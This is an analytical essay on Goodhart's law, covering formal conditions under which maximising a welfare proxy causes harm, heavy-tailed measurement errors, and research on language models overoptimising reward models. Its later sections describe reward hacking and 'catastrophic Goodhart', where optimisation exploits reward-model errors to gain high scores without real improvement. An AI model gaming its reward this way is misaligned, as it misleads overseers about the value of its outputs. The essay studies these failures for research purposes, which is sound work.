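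This proof does not depend on G, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a planner who maximises one feature only because it has tended to correlate with another that people care about. If the two features compete for resources, the one people care about ends at its minimum, however strongly they correlated before.

The proof depends on every omitted feature taking resources to maintain. If beautiful surroundings reduce the resources needed to keep people happy, cutting beauty may save no resources overall, and a planner who counts only happiness will preserve some of it.

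Whether a measure fails also depends on which decisions the planner controls. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on how to model the problem, uses the example of the nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails. That number is a good guide to how many machines to install, because machines affect the value of the output only through the number of nails. But it is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one smaller. Similarly, a government could safely use an income index to choose between two tax-collection systems, but could do damage by using it to set working hours.

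### When the end state is bad

An omitted feature can fall to its minimum without making the outcome worse. Neth gives an example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, the good G = x + 2y and the proxy M = y, where neither x nor y can fall below zero. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to G. Both G and M are therefore highest when x is 0 and y is 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level u, the states that resources allow and in which G is at least u must form a compact set, one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must either exceed the available resources or push G below u. The example just given violates this condition, which ignores the floors, because y can rise and x can fall forever while G stays at 4.

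Their main theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if, for every level u, every subset proxy and every feature the proxy omits, that feature's floor can be set low enough that full optimisation drives G to u or below.

Compactness leads to this result because it ensures that, among the feasible states in which G is at least u, one has the highest M. If the floor is low enough, some of the omitted feature in that state can be traded for more of a counted one, which raises M further. An optimiser that keeps raising M towards its maximum must therefore eventually pass the highest M possible when G is at least u, and in every state beyond that point G is below u.

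Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that are enough to ensure it. They define a feature's sensitivity as the good gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity declines towards zero as the feature grows, each extra unit uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, and total benefit and total resource use are each sums of the separate features' contributions. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research edited by Rohin Shah, describes the first condition as diminishing marginal returns. That condition is plausible for most parts of welfare. The addition of benefits is less plausible, since money does more for someone healthy enough to use it. But Compactness could hold even if these conditions fail.

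### Two objections to Compactness

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, G is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and the planner maximises x alone. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the planner harms only the society that starts at (3, 3). The one that starts at (2, 2) gains a little, because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough. If beauty could fall to −0.3, the end state would be worth 3.96, and the society that started at (2, 2) would lose too. So a forecaster can't use Compactness to predict harm without also knowing how far each neglected feature can fall.

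The condition is too strong because it excludes any G with a lower limit. Suppose G is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as x + y does. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) still lowers G from 0.998 to 0.986, but Compactness now fails because G is at least 0 in every feasible state. Total human welfare also has a lower limit, and so is excluded, if the population is finite and each life can go only so badly.

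Both problems have the same cause. The feasible states always form a compact set in this model, so whether Compactness holds depends entirely on how G behaves in states below the floors, and those states can't occur.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's replacements refer only to feasible states. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where G is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising M puts all the omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it must leave G below its highest feasible value. Neth supports the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A fair settlement would be unlikely to leave every party omitted from the proxy with nothing.

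Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. Full optimisation of M must then cause harm. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best feasible state is at least as good as today's, so it can't have that feature at its floor.

In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the society starts, because the best state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32. Actual Balance depends on the starting state. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the society starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails if it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

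The conditions also differ in how definite a good they presuppose.

| Condition | What must be true | What follows from full optimisation | What G has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Far enough in any direction, states become unaffordable or worse than any chosen level | G falls to any chosen level, if the floor is low enough | A scale on which differences between states have relative sizes |
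| Minimal Balance | Every best feasible state keeps some omitted feature above its floor | A shortfall | The set of best feasible states |
| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature is above its floor today, and losing it entirely would make things worse than today | Harm | A ranking of states, which may be incomplete |

Someone who doubts that welfare has a numerical scale can therefore still accept a forecast of harm if they can compare today's world with one that lacks the omitted feature. Minimal Balance requires a definite best state, though not a ranking of the states below it, and people who agree about what would be a disaster often disagree about utopia. Actual Balance is more useful for policy.

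Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be to predict harm. Suppose an index omits friendships at work and friendships among neighbours, and either kind can largely make up for the loss of the other. Losing one would not necessarily make life worse than it is today, so Actual Balance could fail to hold. But an optimiser would eliminate both, and people would be much worse off. We can predict harm if every feasible state with all the omitted features at their floors is worse than today's.

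*Constructing Goodhart* suggests a reason to expect today's world to be balanced. If a change improves one aspect of a factory without damaging another, everyone agrees to it and it usually happens quickly. Most real systems have therefore already made all such improvements, so raising one measure means giving up something else. This explains why a proxy that worked well in a badly run system can do damage in a well-run one.

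However, it supports Actual Balance only in part. In Neth's example, the state with no happiness and 4.25 of beauty offers no free improvements, yet it is badly lopsided. Maximising happiness from there takes society past the best state to one with the same G as at the start. The essay similarly notes that pressure to produce more nails may help for a while in a factory with a culture of perfectionism. Governments also probably do not adopt every improvement that hurts nobody.

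### What the loss is worth

Shortfall and harm, which Neth calls ideal and actual proxy loss, lead to different advice. Harm can't exceed the shortfall, because today's state can't be better than the best feasible one.

Neth uses the shortfall, about 2.40 in his example, to decide whether measuring everything that matters is worth the cost. If a planner could learn to measure beauty at a cost of c, maximising the full good would be worth 6.64 − c, which is better than maximising happiness alone if c is below 2.40. But the planner could also do nothing. From (3, 3), doing nothing is worth 6, so the better measure is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64. From (2, 2), the limit is still 2.40. These comparisons need a common scale for welfare and cost, which neither balance condition requires.

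### When a proxy is close enough

A measure that is nearly right everywhere is safe to maximise. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, derives this for an AI system that makes purchases on a person's behalf while maximising an approximation of that person's welfare. Let s° be the best feasible option and s* the one with the highest proxy score. By definition, M(s*) ≥ M(s°). Since M = G + ξ, this means that

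G(s*) + ξ(s*) ≥ G(s°) + ξ(s°), so G(s°) − G(s*) ≤ ξ(s*) − ξ(s°).

If the gap ξ lies between −ε and ε for every feasible option, the right-hand side is at most 2ε. So if a satisfaction survey is never wrong by more than half a point, the programme with the highest score is worth at most one point less than the best programme. The loss is a full point when the best programme is worth 8 but scores 7.5, and the planner picks another that also scores 7.5 but is worth 7.

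An error that is the same for every option does no damage, because it cancels out when the options are compared. The damage depends on how much the gap between M and G varies. When M is G minus one feature's contribution, the shortfall can't exceed the difference between the most and the least that feature could contribute across all feasible states. In Neth's example, beauty can contribute anything from 0 to 4.25, so the shortfall can't exceed 4.25, and it is actually 2.40. A feature that could change welfare only slightly is therefore safe to leave out, even if it falls to its floor.

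The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy is accurate only on average. For example, the survey might score 999 of 1,000 programmes exactly right, the best of which is worth 9, but give a 10 to the remaining programme, which is worth nothing. The planner would then choose the worthless programme, even though the average error is only 0.01.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that separates errors in the two directions:

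shortfall ≤ min over s of {[G(s°) − G(s)] + [G(s) − M(s)]} + max over s of [M(s) − G(s)].

The first part is small if at least one good option gets a fair score, but the last part is small only if no option gets a score that is much too high. Badly overrating a single poor programme can therefore be ruinous, even though underrating most of the good ones may do little damage. Buckman and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should lower the scores of options about which it has little evidence.

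Cross and colleagues show that average accuracy guarantees little. They consider a bounded world that can vary continuously, in which G runs from 0 to 1. However strictly one limits the size of errors and how often the proxy may exceed that size, some proxy meets both limits and still scores highest exactly where G is lowest. They construct one by adding a spike to G at the worst state, thin enough that a test will rarely land on it. If the spike covered a thousandth of the options, a random check of 100 options would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

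Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy is artificial, but Buckman and colleagues give a reason to expect large overestimates in practice. They study software that learns how to act from a fixed set of records. Bad courses of action usually far outnumber good ones, and the records contain little about most of them, so the software will probably overrate some bad ones and choose one of those. A ministry that searches through thousands of untried programmes faces much the same risk.

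### Where optimisation leads, but not how soon

All the results about omitted features describe what happens when M reaches or approaches its maximum, but they give no rate. In Neth's example, the states (2, 4) and (4, 2) both use up all the resources, are worth 6, and lead to the same end state when the planner maximises happiness. G rises to 6.64 before falling if the planner starts from (2, 4), but falls immediately from (4, 2).

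Sensitivity explains the difference. At (2, 4), a unit of resources does four times as much good when spent on happiness as on beauty, while at (4, 2) the ratio is reversed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Suppose the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivities at the start and values changes in them just as G does, and the optimiser gives up omitted features only as far as it needs to. Then G rises with M as long as the world stays close enough to where it began, which is why they suggest updating the proxy as conditions change. But they don't show how close it must stay, and working out sensitivities takes much more knowledge of G than Actual Balance does. If the optimiser is wasteful, no distance is safe, because it might sacrifice any amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in M.

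Real optimisers may also never get near the maximum. A government, for example, has limited powers and faces elections. Unrelated events can move omitted features up or down. Neth's basic model leaves out uncertainty and people who game the measure, though he shows that the results hold for uncertain prospects if each feature stands for its expected value. The theorems do not cover a proxy that counts every feature but gives some the wrong weights.

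In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) question whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's show an unavoidable danger, since a designer might easily avoid them. Their own model measures how many bits of information about the designer's preferences the proxy contains, instead of counting missing features. They give conditions under which a capable enough agent pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Under those conditions, adding a forgotten feature to an index would not make it safe for a very powerful optimiser to pursue. But they also prove that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A forecast based on omitted features therefore has to account for the optimiser's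 strength.

### An index without friendship or autonomy

Suppose the government replaces its life-satisfaction survey with an index of income, health and schooling, which omits friendship. People have friends now, so Actual Balance holds if every feasible society without any friendship would be worse than today's, however rich, healthy and educated its members were. Most people would probably accept this, and they could do so without deciding how many years of schooling a friend is worth. Adherents of all three theories of welfare could accept it too, because objective-list theorists value friendship in itself, most people want friends, and friendship is a major source of pleasure, which this index doesn't count either.

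It is less clear that the government would drive friendship to its floor. Friendship competes with the index for time, because people can't spend the same evening working and seeing friends. But it may also help to keep people healthy and in work. Let x be the index and f friendship, with G = x + f, and suppose the limit on resources is

x²/(1 + f) + f ≤ 8,

so that friendship has a cost of its own but makes the index cheaper to raise. Without any friendship, the index can't exceed 2.8. It reaches its maximum of 4.5 when f is 3.5, so a planner who cares only about the index will keep that much friendship. The best state for people has about 6.7 of friendship and an index of only 3.2. It is worth about 9.9, compared with 8 at the planner's choice. A society that starts with an index of 3 and friendship of 6 therefore ends up worse off by 1, although friendship never comes near its floor. An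 omitted feature that helps the index tends to fall to whatever level serves the index best.

The government also can't eliminate friendship entirely, so the relevant floor is the lowest level its policies could bring about. If longer working hours and frequent relocation could at most halve the time people spend with friends, we should compare today's society with a richer, healthier one that has half as much friendship. Many people might prefer the second, in which case Actual Balance would fail, as it does at (2, 2) in Neth's example, although there could still be a large shortfall.

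Autonomy has less protection of this kind. An administration that chose everyone's diet, occupation and course of study might raise all three parts of the index, at least for a time. The floor may also fall as the means of influencing people improve. Perrier raises this concern about AI systems that shape what people notice, believe and want. An index that did little damage under a weak administration could become harmful under a stronger one, even with the same formula.

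Adding life satisfaction to the index might not solve the problem. Perrier argues that autonomy is valuable in itself and also affects the value of other things, because satisfying a desire that someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one that a person formed freely. On that view, reported satisfaction is worth less as autonomy declines, even if every answer is sincere. A hedonist, by contrast, would see no loss if manipulation made people content and they stayed content, and so would predict no harm from an index that measured their contentment accurately but left out autonomy.

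## The view that rare large errors decide the outcome

A measure can score 999 programmes in 1,000 correctly and still lead a planner to choose the one it gets wrong. How likely this is depends on how common large errors are compared with excellent programmes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang forecast the result by treating each option's good G and gap ξ as random draws and working out how much good the highest-scoring options do on average. A forecaster using this method needs to know the tails of both distributions, meaning how quickly larger values become rare, but doesn't need a list of what the measure leaves out. Large values become rare very fast under a bell curve and much more slowly under a heavy tail, where a few enormous values can dominate the top of the ranking.

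### Four outcomes under strong selection

Suppose the government keeps only the programmes that score above m, and continues to raise m. Let g(m) be the average good of the remaining programmes, and r(m) the correlation between score and good among them.

g(m) = E[G | M > m], and r(m) = Corr(G, M | M > m).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes by what happens to g and r as m approaches the highest possible score.

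| Outcome | Average good g(m) | Correlation r(m) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Approaches the highest value G can take | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches the highest value G can take | Approaches zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the highest value | Any |
| Strong | Approaches the lowest value G can take | Any |

(At one point they write the gap as G − M, but their lemmas and proofs use M − G, as here, so the results need no conversion.)

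The definitions overlap. A correlation that stays positive while shrinking towards zero satisfies the first two definitions, and every strong case also counts as weak. Using the more specific label is simplest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's "strong" law is broader, since it requires only that r turn negative.

A weak failure is a lasting shortfall, and whether it also does harm depends on how good the government's present policies are. These theorems compare selection with picking an option at random, and a country's present policies are probably much better than a random draw from everything a ministry could try. If g falls back to the average of all options, the result could therefore be a disaster.

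### When the errors follow a bell curve

Let G and ξ be independent, with the same bell-curve distribution centred on zero. Someone who knows only their sum, m, has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other, so E[G | M = m] = E[ξ | M = m]. The two expectations add up to m, which gives

E[G | M = m] = m/2.

This is the regressional effect again, and selection keeps helping however far the government takes it.

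Meanwhile, the correlation among the survivors weakens. If both variances are 1, r(m) is roughly √2/m for large m. The survivors' scores bunch together just above the threshold while their true worth stays spread out, so small differences in score become less informative about which survivor is best. In this benign case, a ministry that watched only the correlation among its top programmes would see it decline and might abandon a measure that was still doing good.

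The argument for m/2 assumes only that the two distributions are identical, so it also holds if both have heavy tails, provided their averages are finite. A heavy-tailed error is therefore not enough to cause failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a sharper result for power laws, under which doubling a large value divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed factor. Among the top options, the correlation between M and G approaches 1 if the gap has the thinner tail and turns negative if the gap has the thicker tail.

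### An error that strikes once in a thousand

Now let G follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error ξ be 10 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. An option's chance of having the error does not depend on how good it is.

| Options scoring above | Share of all options | Share of these with the error | Mean good | Mean good if errors never happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
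| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 0.00 | 5.19 |

At first the errors hardly matter, because good options greatly outnumber them. But errors are about thirty times as common as options with G above 4, so nearly every option that scores above 4 is an ordinary one with a false score.

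Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. A small random pilot would probably contain no errors. The correlation between M and G over all options is 0.95, far higher than any real welfare measure is likely to achieve.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule for heavy-tailed gaps. If the overall correlation is ρ, selection should be no narrower than about the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options. For ρ = 0.99 that is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require ρ = 0.99995. In this example, a government following the rule would stop at the top 32 per cent, where the mean good is about 1.1. The mean good peaks at about 2.4, when the government selects the top 0.8 per cent. The rule comes from other distributions, so the example doesn't refute it, but it shows how much good can be lost by stopping at a safe point when the forecaster knows only the correlation.

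The example also shows a weakness in the four definitions. Every error here has the same size, so almost all options scoring above 10 have the error, and the best of them score highest. The mean good therefore rises again, to 2.37 among options scoring above 12, and keeps rising without limit. This counts as no failure under the definitions because they describe only the limit of infinite selection, but a government needs to know what will happen at the level of selection it will actually apply.

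### Why the shape of the tail matters

Suppose every option is worth either 0 or 1, and one option scores 10. Either it is worth 1 and the score is off by 9, or it is worth 0 and the score is off by 10. How strongly the score supports the conclusion that the option is worth 1 depends on how much more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

If a good option is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0, a score of 10 means an error of 9 for the good option or 10 for the bad one. Under a bell curve with variance 1, the error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the option is good. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, it is 2.7 times as likely, and the ratio is the same at every score. Under a power law whose density falls as 1/x⁴, it is 1.5 times as likely, and at a score of 100 the ratio falls to 1.04, so the score is almost no evidence about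 whether the option is good.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Whether or Where?* for cases when the good has upper and lower limits and the gap is independent of it.

| Tail of the gap | Example | Average good under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner than exponential | Bell curve | Rises to the highest possible value |
| Exponential | Laplace distribution | Levels off between the average and the highest value |
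| Heavier than exponential | Power law, log-normal | Returns to the average of all options |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found the last two patterns in particular cases. When they simulated a log-normal gap, the average good rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that this calculation may be unreliable, and Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that a second rise could not last.

The tail determines whether failure eventually happens, but not how strong selection must be before it does. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, both the good and the gap follow power laws, and the gap has a much thicker tail but a standard deviation only 1/256 of the good's. The correlation between the measure and the good turns negative only when selection reaches about the top one in four million options. Few governments will ever compare that many programmes, but an AI system that searches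 automatically could.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent failure

AI developers commonly train a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. To stop the first model from exploiting the second's mistakes, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL distance, a standard measure of how far training has moved the distribution of answers from its starting point. Training then maximises

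E[M] − β × (KL distance),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this safeguard can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail.

Suppose the trained model behaves as before, except that it gives answers scoring above some very high level t with probability c/t. Those answers add at least about c to the average score. Their cost in KL distance is approximately

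(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(M > t)],

where P(M > t) is the chance that the original model would have given such an answer. Let c be 10, and suppose P(M > t) is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. At t = 1,000, the cost is about 0.16. At t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.0003, for at least the same gain. By contrast, if P(M > t) is e⁻ᵗ, the cost is about 10 at both levels. Under a heavy tail the developer can therefore have any average score for a KL distance as close to zero as desired.

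If G has a light tail, a tiny KL distance also guarantees that the average good barely changes. A model can then have an enormous score and be no better than the untrained one, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them, and they expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds.

The penalty works when the errors are independent of the good and have a light tail. The best model under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a number proportional to e^(M/β), which equals e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β). Because the errors are independent of the good, the second factor doesn't change how strongly training favours good answers. Weakening the penalty therefore increases the average good, just as it would if there were no errors.

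Capping the score also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developers capped its rewards. Likewise, a welfare planner who capped the measured benefit of each programme would have no reason to prefer eradicating a disease to a smaller success that already reached the cap.

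### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL distance of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

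This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't explain why language models had already got worse when other experimenters optimised them hard against small reward models. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the good, harder optimisation would keep helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

Newer measurements support them. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In about 71 per cent of cases, wrong answers scored lower on average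 but their scores varied more. If the reward models' errors were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers would vary equally.

This pattern can make selection fail even with bell curves. The highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). Correct answers (c) start ahead because their mean is higher, but wrong answers (w) gain faster because their spread is wider, and they catch up at about

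N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For one reward model on school mathematics, the means were −2.8 and −4.0 and the standard deviations were about 0.70 and 1.18, so N* is about 22. For another on harder problems, the means were −0.8 and −5.2 and the standard deviations were about 4.36 and 4.47, so N* has more than 300 digits. These figures average over many problems, so they only illustrate the formula. But they show how sensitive the breaking point is to a small difference between the two standard deviations, which a forecaster would have to estimate very precisely.

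Averages over many problems can also hide the damage. With one reward model, accuracy across all problems rose from 33 per cent at N = 32 to 39 per cent at N = 8,192. But on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified over-optimisation, it fell from 16 to 5 per cent.

Gui and colleagues looked for failures across 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were right less often than average. In three of those six, choosing by score was worse than choosing at random even at the smallest N, and it lowered accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. Failure was therefore uncommon, but N went no higher than 32, so the study tested little beyond the top 3 per cent of scores. They stress that a set of answers can't rule out a decline when N is larger than the number of answers in the set.

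Their results also count against relying on tails alone. They tested how well different statistics predicted where limiting N would help, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance. A statistic based on how often the top-scoring answers were right reached 0.98, but the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers did almost as well (0.97). The spread of the top scores, which doesn't show which answers were right, reached only 0.36. Kwa and colleagues likewise had information only about scores, because they measured the tail of M and not of ξ.

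The tail may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated it separately for 500 prompts and found that it varied widely. However, the paper calls a tail heavy when many scores crowd near the top of a bounded scale, so its results don't show how common extreme errors are.

### Dropping the assumption of independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the gap to depend on the good. In their first case, G and ξ together follow a joint bell curve with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m,

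E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the good rises at 0.67 of the rate of m if c is 0, at 0.6 if c is 0.5, and at the full rate if c is −0.5. When the good varies more than the gap, as it does here, dependence between them changes the speed of improvement but not its direction. The direction can change if the gap varies more. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average good is about −m/4. But the measure and the good would then be negatively correlated across all options, so a government could discover the problem without extreme selection.

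Light tails don't guarantee success when the error depends on the good in other ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the good, G, follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when G lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options. As the score rises, the average good approaches 1 (not 0, as they state), so selection stops helping even though much better options exist. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error follows a bell curve whose spread is greatest where the good is lowest, extreme selection drives the good to that lowest value. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

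In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the gap has a heavy tail and its largest values occur mainly where the good is small. G follows an exponential distribution, the chance that ξ exceeds x is 1/xᵏ, and

E[G | M > m] ≈ 1/mᵏ.

The good therefore falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, which is a strong failure. At m = 10, the average good is 0.01 if k is 2 and 0.0001 if k is 4. The gap with k = 4 has the lighter tail but does more damage, because in this construction a large error implies a worse option than it does with k = 2. So when errors depend on the good, a heavier tail does not always mean greater danger.

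El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case is more disturbing for anyone who plans to validate a measure, because the measure would pass the usual tests for bias and precision. At every level of G, the gap averages zero and has the same variance. But its tail gets heavier as G gets worse, and selecting on the measure drives the average good down without limit. To predict this, a forecaster would have to know the gap's tail separately for good and bad options.

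### Extreme happiness without a good life

A 0-to-10 survey can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because no answer exceeds 10. But selection fails as soon as false high scores outnumber true ones at the level the government is aiming for, and the one-in-a-thousand example shows that this can happen well within a bounded scale.

Programmes that truly raise a country's average satisfaction from 6 to 9 must be extremely rare, if any exist. A government could also raise the reported average to 9 by putting a euphoric drug in the water supply or by making people afraid to give a low answer. An ordinary ministry would rarely propose such methods, but they may still be much less rare than programmes that achieve the same rise by improving people's lives. If so, a modest gain in the score is good evidence that lives have improved, but a very large gain suggests that the score rose for some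 other reason.

How heavy the tail is depends on the theory of welfare. For the drugged population, a hedonist would find little or no gap between measured and actual welfare if the euphoria was real and lasting, while an objective-list theorist could find a huge one. When frightened people claim to be happy, the gap is large on either theory.

On a bounded scale, the gap between M and G cannot be independent of G unless the gap never varies. If M and G both run from 0 to 10, an overestimate of 8 can occur only where G is 2 or less, so the largest possible overestimates occur only for bad options. Officials probably add to this dependence, since those whose programmes have failed have the most reason to manipulate the answers.

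El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the good has no lower limit, the gap between the score and the good may have a long tail even when the score does not, because some options are catastrophes that receive ordinary scores. For example, a programme might keep average satisfaction at 7 while it tortures a few prisoners whom the survey never reaches. The danger then depends less on the design of the measure than on how common disasters are among the options. They describe this as speculative, since their theorems assume independence and this gap would probably violate that assumption.

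They also simulate how such a gap could arise in a recommendation system. Users are most satisfied by content close to their current taste, but that taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The designers know each user's original taste but underestimate the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction was expected to score 61,099 but scored only 986. The best available algorithm scored 56,539. Actual satisfaction here includes the satisfaction of tastes that the system itself created, so the loss in welfare could be greater.

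The simulation's designers could detect the error because they had written down the true satisfaction function, just as Gui and colleagues could check which programs worked. A government would need comparable evidence about how people fare under its highest-scoring policies, and sceptics doubt that anyone can ever know what happens at these extremes.

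## The view that failure can be forecast from human ratings

Suppose the ministry has 300 past programmes, and several assessors have independently judged how much good each one did. It could compare those judgements with the programmes' scores and estimate how G will change as it favours high scorers more strongly. It would not need to know which features the scores omit or the shape of any tail. AI researchers have taken this approach furthest, because they can repeat an optimisation many times and measure exactly how strong it was.

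### Curves for reward models

Most of this work measures optimisation pressure by the KL distance, written d below. As OpenAI explains, keeping only the best 1 per cent of answers gives d = ln 100, or about 4.6. Picking the best of n answers gives

d = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.19 for the best of two, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this scale to trace how answers improve and then get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. With the gold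 score in the role of G, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain in G = α√d − βd

reinforcement learning: gain in G = √d × (α − β ln √d).

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β describes how fast the proxy's errors erode it. In the best-of-n formula, G peaks at √d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL distance. For example, if answers are best when n is 20, they become worse than unselected answers only when n exceeds about 10,000. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, the corresponding factor is about 7.4. Further optimisation can therefore lower G over a wide range while leaving it above its starting value.

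Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model, so they could predict the highest gold score for a reward model of a given size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

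Because the gold score eventually fell, the smaller reward models' errors can't have been merely independent bell-curve noise.

These curves have two drawbacks for a forecaster. First, reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so a breaking point measured for one method doesn't apply to the other. Second, fitting a curve requires gold scores for answers that someone has already optimised quite hard. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on summarisation could typically reach a d of about 10 before the true objective began to fall, but it had to optimise that far to find this out.

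*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in d. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exploit, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

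### What one number can guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses geometry to derive a worst-case guarantee that requires only a rough idea of how closely M and G agree at the start. Suppose the ministry divides a fixed budget among many programmes, and each pound spent on a given programme always has the same effect. Each way of dividing the budget is then a point in space, and these points form a solid with flat faces because no programme can receive a negative amount. M rises fastest in one fixed direction and G in another, and θ is the angle between them.

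A ministry that starts inside the solid moves straight in M's direction, and G rises too if θ is less than 90°. When some programme's budget eventually reaches zero, the ministry has hit a face of the solid and must slide along it, at an angle φ to M's direction. In the worst case, M's direction lies between the path and G's direction, so the path is at an angle of φ + θ to G's direction, and G falls if φ + θ is more than 90°.

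The ministry should therefore stop optimising when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when M starts to rise at less than sin θ times its original rate. This threshold is half the original rate for θ = 30° and 17 per cent of it for θ = 10°. Each new face turns the path further from M's direction, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

In simulated environments such as small grids, G rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It requires an upper limit for the angle θ, which a designer might estimate from expert judgements. If the true angle is larger than that limit, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

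Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a correlation instead of an angle, requiring only that M and G have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that current behaviour produces. In their traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as people drive normally. M can still be very wrong in situations that rarely or never arise now. They consider such errors realistic, and because of these errors, guarantees for measures that are nearly right everywhere often don't apply. They say a system has hacked its reward when optimising M leaves G lower than under current behaviour, which is harm in the sense used here.

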